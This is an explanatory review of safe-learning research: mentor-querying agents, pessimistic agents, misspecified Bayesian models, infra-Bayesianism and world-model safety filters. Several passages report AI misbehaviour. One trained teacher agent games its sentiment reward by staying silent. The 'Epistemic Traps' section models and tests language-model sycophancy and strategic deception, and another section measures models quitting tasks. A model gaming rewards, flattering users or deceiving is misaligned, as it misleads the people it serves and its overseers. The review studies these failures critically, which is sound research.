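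In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer, so the same decision suits both. If the risk jumps at 3 mm and the input records size as a single number, the assumption may fail. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that encoding or L, but it needs to measure how far each new situation is from earlier ones.

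The model also requires the mentor's action to depend only on what the agent can see. If the mentor has a map of warm springs and the robot knows only the thickness of the ice, the mentor will make different decisions about ponds that look identical to the robot.

### Why asking only sometimes can fail

Local generalization alone is not enough to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks its mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to one. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

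The construction uses random inputs between 0 and 1, divided into equal sections, and two possible actions. In each section, one action is always safe, while the other is safe at the edges and most dangerous in the middle. The safe action varies between sections without a pattern, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%. The number of sections has to be chosen carefully, because with a million sections each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

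Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. A stricter measure is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best learner. The class of rules "cross if the ice is thicker than c", with one rule for each c, has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can keep picking thicknesses close to the unknown limit. Regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region.

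The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random steps and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever the mentor has not already chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation. This limits the damage from each mistake, since any mistaken action is one that the mentor chose in a similar situation. The algorithm requires closer similarity for longer planned runs, which is how the total risk can fall as T grows.

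### Earning reward without resets

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2025 paper also considers reward. It covers MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Regret is the difference between the agent's reward and what the mentor would have earned on a separate run from the same start. If the mentor's first action leads to a state with a reward of one forever and the agent's leads to a state with a reward of zero forever, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. Average regret therefore can't go to zero unless the probability of such an error does too.

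In their proof, Plaut and colleagues convert an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through three reductions. Suppose an algorithm makes at most five mistakes if it sees the mentor's action after every step. If it instead sees that action at only about 1,000 random steps in a run of 10,000, the limit on its expected mistakes rises tenfold, to 50.

The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar situations, which is that the agent asks whenever the nearest relevant example is more than ε away. Each remaining mistake then adds at most L · ε to the risk. If L · ε is 0.002%, 50 mistakes add at most 0.1%.

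The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the added risk. Here that bound is about 10 out of a possible 10,000. Roughly speaking, each mistake gives the agent a small chance of leaving the path the mentor would have taken, and after that it can lose at most one unit of reward per step.

A small ε requires many questions, because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations closely. If n numbers describe a situation, the bounds on average regret and on the share of steps where the agent asks a question both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. This factor reaches 10% after 10,000 steps when n = 1, but takes 10²² steps when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds barely sublinear when n is large and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest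 that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has a list of environment models and updates the posterior probability of each, as in the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined posterior exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This method doesn't require a measure of similarity.

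In the frozen pond example, the agent had three theories: thick ice (94%), thin ice near the bank (5%) and a warm spring (1%). Suppose crossing safely is worth 1, falling through is worth 0 and the detour is worth 0.9. With β at 95%, the agent considers the first two theories. Under the worse of them, crossing is worth 0.98, so the agent crosses. With β at 99.5%, it also considers the spring, under which crossing is worth 0.4, so it takes the detour.

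An agent that always took the detour would never learn about the ice, so the cautious agent sometimes defers to a mentor. Before each action, it samples an environment model and a model of the mentor's policy from its posteriors, and calculates the expected reward of following that mentor in that environment. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose the agent at the pond samples thick ice and a mentor who crosses. Following the mentor has an expected reward of 0.999, and the agent's worst-case value is 0.9. If the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers about 5% of the time in this case.

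Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that, in the limit, the agent's expected future reward at least matches the mentor's. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to catch up. It also compares the two policies from the agent's current position, which means an agent could meet this standard after doing irreparable damage, and protection against such damage requires a separate theorem.

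### Avoiding what has never happened

Let E be an event that has not happened yet, such as the robot falling into water. Cohen and Hutter prove that

probability that the agent's own action is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of a false model divided by w. The false model agrees with the true one until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

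Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors remains c. The posterior of the true model rarely falls far below its prior, for the reason given in the previous section. If β is close enough to 1, the false model therefore stays in the set that the agent considers. Under that model, an action that causes E has a value of zero. The agent chooses an action with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

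The agent doesn't need to be told what E is. The theorem covers every event that the agent's class of models can represent, including dangers the designers never thought of. A false theory of the same kind made the 2024 guardrail block almost every untried action. Here the mentor can refute such a theory by trying the action. If the mentor crosses the pond and the rewards continue, the model that predicted zero reward after a crossing is false.

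The required β can be very close to 1. If it takes 20 bits to describe E, c is about one in a million. With w at 10%, keeping the probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁹. More complicated events need a higher β, which brings in more models and makes the agent more cautious. For a realistic class of models, w would start far below 10%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the true model has a much higher probability when the agent takes over.

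### Objections to relying on models and mentors

Like the 2024 guardrail, the pessimistic agent needs a class of models that includes the true environment. Cohen and Hutter can make this almost certain by including every computable model, but no computer could then calculate the posterior. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms need no model of the environment, but they make a realizability assumption about the mentor, whose policy must belong to a known class.

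All of these results also depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, an agent with almost no regret may have nearly the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if no such mentor exists. The mentor must also answer in time. Since the agent asks mainly about unfamiliar situations, it may often ask for help when the mentor is also least reliable.

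Precedent is an imperfect guide to what is acceptable. If the mentor once drove the robot over a bird's nest and the rewards continued, that act has a precedent, and the theorem does not protect against the agent repeating it. Harmless events can also be unprecedented, such as the first delivery on a Sunday. The theorem also covers only events where the agent takes the last step, so it does not rule out the agent stacking boxes until the mentor's next ordinary action brings them down.

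### Tests of asking for help

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to imitation. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose one model of the mentor crosses 70% of the time, another crosses 50% of the time, and both otherwise take the detour. The imitator then crosses 50% of the time, takes the detour 30% of the time and asks for help 20% of the time. As long as the plausible set includes the true model of the mentor, the imitator is never more likely than the mentor to take a given action.

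They could not test this imitator because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. They think an ensemble of trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

Their experiment instead shows what can go wrong with an ordinary imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and limited how far its behaviour could depart from the language model Mixtral's. With the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score. Human teachers would rarely do this, but Mixtral gave silence enough probability for the agent to exploit. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time.

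*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests simpler rules for when an agent should ask for help. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn to pursue the wrong goal. Help consistently improved performance, but rules based on the agent's internal state asked for it only after the agent had made mistakes, which would be too late if a mistake were irreversible. The internal state did not appear to represent the coin, the intended goal, at all.

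*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding at each step whether an agent should keep control or hand it to an expert, which carries a penalty. The 19 test environments differed from the agents' training tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and handing over at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In ten environments, a trained detector of unfamiliar inputs did significantly worse than simple measures of the agent's confidence in its next action. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues depend on recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly. The benchmark measures reward minus the penalty for help, so it does not show how often any method would prevent a catastrophe.

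For language-model agents, quitting a task is a rough substitute for deferring. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that had incomplete instructions and involved tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. One prompt told the models to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. It raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17.

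The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Even Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 2.2 out of 3, as judged by another language model. Unlike the pessimistic agent, these models had no mentor to continue the task and no rule guaranteeing that they would stop before an irreversible action.

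## What happens when none of the agent's models is true?

The robot at the bridge treats each sensor report as independent evidence. Suppose its sensor takes one reading at each bridge and repeats it, so that ten "sound" reports carry no more information than one. After ten reports, the original robot puts the probability of rot below one in ten million. The robot with interval estimates, which allows for a false "sound" rate of up to 50%, puts it at about 0.07%. The true probability is 5.3%, the same as after a single report.

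Both robots therefore cross when they shouldn't. The original robot waits for two "sound" reports and expects to fall on 0.8% of trips. The robot with intervals waits for five, and its calculated maximum is about 0.6%. Each actually falls on 4% of trips, which is how often a bridge is rotten and its one reading is wrong.

Wider intervals would only have delayed the mistake, because every model in the set treats errors as independent from one look to the next. As long as the highest rate of false "sound" reports is below the 90% rate of "sound" reports on sound bridges, enough "sound" reports will push the agent's belief in rot below any threshold.

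Looking at the same bridge again would not expose the error, because ten identical reports have a probability of 30% under the original model. Ten identical reports at each of ten bridges have a probability of about six in a million, so an engineer who compared the records would soon suspect the sensor. The robot would not detect the problem from the same records, because Bayes' rule only compares the robot's own models with one another.

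The Bayesian guardrail and the pessimistic agent would lose their guarantees here too, because both need a true model.

### The closest false model

A Bayesian agent without a true model often still becomes certain of something. As it gathers data, it settles on the models closest to the truth, where the measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and Q_θ(y) is its probability under model θ, the divergence is

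K(θ) = Σ_y Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / Q_θ(y) )

This is zero if the model is exactly right, and large if the model gives a low probability to things that happen often. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for the case of two models. After t observations,

odds of θ₂ against θ₁ ≈ prior odds · e^(−t · (K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)))

so the model with the larger divergence loses probability exponentially fast.

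When the sensor at a bridge keeps repeating "sound", the divergence is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 for the model "this bridge is sound" and ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 for "this bridge is rotten". The difference is 1.50, so each report divides the odds of rot by e^1.50, or about 4.5. The robot becomes certain that the bridge is sound even if the original reading was an error.

Some misspecified agents never settle on a stable prediction. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that assumes coin flips are independent, with an unknown bias. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's prediction approaches one half, which is a tolerable approximation. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent ends each run by assigning a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop coming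 up. It corrects itself more slowly each time because the runs keep getting longer.

A false model can also be harmless if it gets the number that matters for the decision right. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker pays a progressive income tax but believes that the marginal rate is constant. If the worker fits a straight line to past tax bills, and chance variations in income follow a normal distribution, the slope of the line equals the expected marginal rate at the worker's current effort, so the worker chooses the right amount of effort. A worker who instead believes that the tax is a fixed share of income learns the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and works too much.

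### When actions produce their own evidence

An agent's actions also determine which data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo therefore weight the divergence by σ(x), the share of the time that the agent takes action x:

K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) · Σ_y Q(y | x) · ln( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) )

For a single agent, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a policy σ together with a belief over models that meets two conditions:

- the belief gives positive probability only to models that minimise K(σ, θ);
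- every action that σ uses has the highest expected payoff under that belief.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agent acts sensibly given its belief, and its belief fits the data that its actions produce as well as any of its models can. The equilibrium is named after John Nash and the statistician Robert Berk, who in 1966 studied how posteriors behave when the model is false.

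Their example of an instructor shows how a harmful action can keep generating the data that justifies it. A student performs twice, and the two results are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. After the first performance, the instructor praises or criticises the student, but this feedback has no effect on the second result. The instructor believes the second result equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise, a model that does not allow for regression to the mean.

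Suppose a teacher begins by praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. The students she criticises improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praises get worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise good performances too, although unfair criticism harms her reputation. If that harm is twice the performance's distance above the average, she ends up criticising 81% of students. Those students then improve by 0.33 standard deviations on average and the praised ones decline by 1.43, and both changes are consistent with her belief.

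Experimenting doesn't correct the instructor's false beliefs, since she continues to use both praise and criticism. An agent whose models include the truth can also hold false beliefs about actions it has stopped trying, but it would correct them if it tried those actions often enough, whereas the instructor would need a different model.

Other agents cannot settle on a single action. A monopolist in the same paper can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The low price earns more, but the monopolist considers only a limited range of straight-line demand curves, none of which fits both points. Sales at the low price best fit a curve on which the high price would earn more, while sales at the high price best fit curves on which the low price would. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges the high price one time in 36.

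### Epistemic traps in language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. They claim that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and strategic deception are rational behaviour under a false model of the world. They argue that changing the rewards cannot reliably remove such behaviour, so developers should change what the language model can believe.

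In their model of sycophancy, a chatbot can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Agreeing wins approval with probability p_A and correcting with probability p_C. The chatbot wrongly assumes that these two numbers add up to one, so it has a single parameter θ for the approval of agreement and uses 1 − θ for correction. If it agrees a share π of the time, the value of θ that minimises the divergence is

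θ = π · p_A + (1 − π) · (1 − p_C)

and the chatbot prefers to agree when θ is above one half.

Suppose that users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. A chatbot that always agrees estimates that θ is 0.6, infers that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects estimates that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting. Now suppose the approval rates are 20% and 40%. A chatbot that always agrees infers that users would approve of 80% of corrections, so it switches to correcting. It then infers that they would approve of 60% of agreements and switches back.

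| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Corrects |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either, depending on where it starts |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switches back and forth |

An agent that knew both approval rates would correct the user whenever p_C was higher than p_A. The 50% mark matters only because the two rates are assumed to add up to one. Xu and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and do not derive it from how language models work. Their account of hallucination uses the same equations, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

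Their model of deception restricts what the agent can believe about its chance of getting caught. The agent receives a reward of 100 if it deceives successfully, −100 if it gets caught, and 10 if it is honest. Deception therefore has a higher expected reward than honesty if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent that can only believe the chance is below 45% will deceive forever, however often it gets caught, and one that can only believe it is higher will never deceive. If the agent's possible beliefs lie on both sides of 45%, honesty is an equilibrium but a fragile one, because an honest agent collects no data about the risk, so a belief that the risk is low would fit its experience equally well.

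### Do the tests show that false beliefs cause the behaviour?

Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They did no training. Each language model's prompt included its last ten choices and their results, which the researchers treated as the agent's evidence.

In the sycophancy test, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat. The prompt told the language model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by either agreeing with the user or correcting them. The researchers varied the approval rates for agreement and correction over a 10 × 10 grid and ran 50 steps at each point, ten times. The results resembled the table above. When approval was above 50% for correction and below 50% for agreement, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six systems, and in the opposite case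 it was close to 100%. Results varied widely when both approval rates were high, and the systems switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both were low.

These patterns do not require a false belief. An agent that simply repeats a choice after approval and changes it after disapproval switches on 69% of steps when its two choices have approval rates of 20% and 40%, but on only 16% when the rates are 60% and 90%. An agent with an accurate model could also get stuck on agreement if it rarely tried anything else, and the low temperature setting in this test left little room for random exploration. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask the systems what approval rate they expected for the action they were not taking. If experience with agreement alone moved that estimate as the formula predicts, this would be evidence for the belief the theory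 assumes.

The deception test used the payoffs above and gave each system one of three prompts. The "overconfident" prompt described a hacker who puts the risk of getting caught below 10% and rarely updates this belief, even after failures. The "pessimistic" prompt described a cautious researcher who puts the risk above 90% and puts safety first. The "conflicted" prompt told the system to estimate the risk from how often it had been caught, but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%.

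The systems almost always chose deception with the overconfident prompt, even when they were caught every time, and almost never with the pessimistic prompt, even when there was no risk. The conflicted systems deceived less as the risk rose, but many still deceived sometimes when it exceeded 45%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent's prior determines its safety, whatever the real risk.

The test shows that these systems follow instructions about what to believe, even when ten recent failures in the same prompt contradict those instructions. The prompts also gave the systems different roles and priorities, so the effect may not come from the stated beliefs alone. Nobody measured what the systems believed, and the test provides no evidence that ordinary training produces such beliefs or that they explain deception in deployed systems.

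The proposed remedy is to prevent optimistic beliefs, such as by adding a risk-assessment module that cannot output a probability below a set minimum. This deliberately misspecifies the agent's model, and whether it works depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for successful deception were 10,000 instead of 100, deception would be worthwhile at any risk below 98.9%, so an agent that estimated the risk at 90% would deceive.

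### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Another approach is infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020. It aims to keep a guarantee even though the agent cannot describe its environment completely. Gelb argues that this is the normal situation, because the real world is more complex than any model an agent can compute, and it contains the agent itself and often other agents that are just as complex. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players who each try to learn the other's strategy. A strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may not belong to that class, so a player who learns successfully may use a strategy that the opponent's models cannot represent.

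In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some features of the world and leave others open. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) gives the example of a hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is zero, which leaves the remaining bits unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. Robust MDPs use the same rule, but an infra-Bayesian agent can have many such hypotheses and learn which of them hold. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of only one recommended action in each state and allow any result from the others.

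In the bridge example, a suitable hypothesis is that the first reading has the measured error rates and later readings may depend on earlier ones in any way. This set of distributions includes independent errors, exact repetition and everything in between. Under every distribution in the set, a robot that crosses only after a "sound" first report falls on at most 4% of trips. More readings cannot improve this bound, because they may just repeat the first. If falls are permitted on at most 2% of trips, the robot takes the detour, which is correct for the repeating sensor even if the designer never considered repetition specifically.

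Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, who is good at predicting people, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no connection with Omega's choice of question, so he expects to gain five cents and bets. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong, so his expected loss is actually 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a hypothesis that doesn't specify how Omega chooses the question. Her worst-case expected payoff from betting is negative, so she declines.

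### Why the update needs a memory of what did not happen

An agent that plans for the worst case also has to update on what it sees. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and then taking the worst case of the results, can contradict the agent's own plan.

Diffractor and Kosoy show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it names the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

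Before the flip, the best plan without randomisation is always to say "tails", which earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side that comes up would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads, naive updating changes nothing, because both environments gave heads the same probability. Each reply now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent. A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" after heads would then make the agent abandon its plan, even though switching had a much lower worst case than the plan before the flip.

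The naive update discards the reward that the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That amount is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, after weighting by the probability of tails. Adding it back restores the plan:

| Reply after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

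An infra-Bayesian agent therefore stores each distribution as a pair (m, b). Here m assigns weights to possible histories, and b is a fixed amount of reward. After an observation,

m becomes m restricted to the histories that fit the observation;

b becomes b + the expected reward, under the old m, from the histories that do not fit.

The agent then rescales all the pairs together, which doesn't affect how it ranks its options. It never rescales them separately, because the total weight left in m reflects how well each distribution predicted the observation. If a hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. To stay consistent, the agent must remember what it would have done in situations that never arose, and the reward it would have received in them.

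### What the agent can learn

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) applied these ideas to bandits and proved limits on regret, leaving the extension to reinforcement learning open. Kosoy and Pathak study when a computer can achieve such limits in reasonable time. In their setting, one hypothesis h* is true in the sense that it correctly limits what can happen after each action. In each round the agent picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that h* allows, and the agent sees the outcome. If V* is the best worst-case reward that an agent could guarantee by knowing h*, the regret over T rounds is

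R_T = T · V* − expected total reward

The guarantee for a standard bandit algorithm compares its performance with that of the best action in the actual environment. This agent's guarantee compares its performance only with V*, but it holds even if the environment changes from round to round in ways the agent cannot model.

In a simplified version of their algorithm, the agent keeps a deliberately narrow guess at the possible average outcomes of each action and picks the action with the best worst case within that guess. It repeats the action many times and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the guess, the agent widens the guess. Otherwise, the action is earning roughly what the agent expected. The agent may never learn all the outcomes that h* allows, but it doesn't need to know about those the adversary never uses.

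The full algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. It requires a linear relationship between actions and average outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm.

### A working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions. The set can be infinite, but the worst case always occurs at one of its corners, so the program stores only the corners, and updating never creates new ones. As a check, the researchers gave the agent hypotheses with a single distribution each, and its choices exactly matched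 a Bayesian agent's.

In one test, an agent chooses between two arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per step than the other arm would have earned, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could average 0.5 less. The comparison agents were Bayesians who were certain of one particular pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

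Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. The agent took only the first box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is optimal. However, the researchers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance is 1% per pull, in runs of 100 pulls. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

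| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses that the Bayesian agent with a bad prior suffered. But every agent in this test had the true world among its hypotheses. The failing Bayesian agent gave that world too little probability, so the experiment measures the harm from a bad prior, not from misspecification.

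The program also handles only stateless problems, in which an action affects the current reward but not the situation that follows. It could not represent a robot that moves around, let alone one that cannot see where it is. It works with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues say they have begun work on multi-step problems.

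### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

The fourth row of the table shows how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious. When almost all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm nearly every time and earned about 30 per run instead of 70. An agent that must commit to one arm gets a higher average reward by avoiding the trap only if more than 4% of worlds are risky. An operator with good evidence that the share is 1% loses a lot of reward by ignoring that evidence. But if nobody can say whether the share is 1% or 50%, or if a single catastrophe is unacceptable, average reward is a poor basis for choosing between agents.

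The theory allows less cautious agents, because the worst case applies within each hypothesis and the agent can put ordinary probabilities on the hypotheses themselves. Suppose the robot at the bridge is 95% confident that the sensor's errors are independent, and gives 5% to the hypothesis that later readings may depend on earlier ones in any way. If it crosses after two "sound" reports, its probability of a fall is 0.8% under independence and at most 4% otherwise. Its overall probability of a fall is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.96%, so the robot can cross. This upper bound stays at or below 2% as long as the robot's confidence in independence is at least 62.5%.

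This makes the robot useful again, but the 2% limit now depends on the 95% figure. If the sensor does repeat its readings, the robot falls on 4% of trips, as the original robot did. An engineer has to choose between protecting against an unknown dependence and keeping the robot more useful by assuming that the dependence is unlikely.

### When every hypothesis is violated

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, because at least one hypothesis must still be correct in what it does specify. The hypothesis that anything may happen always meets this requirement, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward, so any useful guarantee depends on a claim that could be wrong.

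A small violation adds little risk over a short run. Suppose one model in a hypothesis predicts the next observation almost correctly, so that at every step, whatever has happened before, its probability for any event is off by at most ε. Over n steps, the probability of harm then exceeds the hypothesis's limit by at most nε. With ε at 0.1% and 20 steps, that adds at most two percentage points. The error is far larger for the repeating sensor if the robot assumes independence. After a false "sound" report, the model gives another one a probability of 20%, although another is certain.

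Large violations leave no guarantee, and the agent may be unable to detect them. Esponda and Pouzo exclude from their theory the extreme case in which an event occurs that has zero probability under every model. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, which a program can at least detect and treat as a reason to stop. More often, the evidence looks ordinary. Suppose the operator accepts falls on 5% of trips, so the robot crosses after a "sound" first report. Suppose also that someone has painted over the rot on every rotten bridge. The first reading is now wrong at every rotten bridge, and the robot falls on 20% of trips instead of at most 4%. Each individual report is still common under the robot's models. The change is visible only across many bridges, where 92% of first reports are "sound" instead of 76%. The operator could detect this difference without losing a robot by having it record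 readings at 100 bridges before crossing any.

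## What happens in practice when a learned world model is wrong?

Nobody can write down the probability of every camera image in every state, so engineers who build robots with cameras usually train the environment model on recordings. The resulting world model is a neural network that predicts what will follow each possible action. Its predictions are never exactly right, so a safety method that relies on it starts with a somewhat misspecified model.

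### A safety filter built on a world model

A world model compresses camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that should contain everything needed for prediction. At each step, one part of the network predicts the next latent state, ẑ, from the current one and the action. An encoder then uses the new image to correct ẑ, which gives the new z. The latent state serves as a belief, but the network learns how to update it during training instead of applying Bayes' rule, and the individual numbers have no fixed meaning.

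From recordings labelled safe or failed, engineers also train a classifier l(z) that is negative when the latent state shows a failure. The safety filter needs one more quantity, the value V(z), which is the lowest level that l will reach if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(ẑ′) }

where ẑ′ is the predicted latent state after action a. A negative value means that, according to the world model, failure is unavoidable. Because the equation takes a minimum instead of a sum, safe steps cannot make up for a crash.

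Reinforcement learning handles a discounted version more easily:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min{ l(z), max over a of V(ẑ′) }

Discounting can hide distant failures. Suppose l is 1 in safe states and −1 after a crash, and a crash is unavoidable in k steps. The equation then gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, V is positive whenever the crash is 14 or more steps away, so γ must be close to 1 if the robot needs a long warning.

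When a policy proposes an action, the filter computes V for the predicted next state. If V is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a fallback policy, trained to keep V high, takes over. A shield based on belief supports uses a transition graph that engineers supply, but in this filter the encoder, predictor, classifier, value function and fallback policy are all learned, and an error in any of them can let a dangerous action through.

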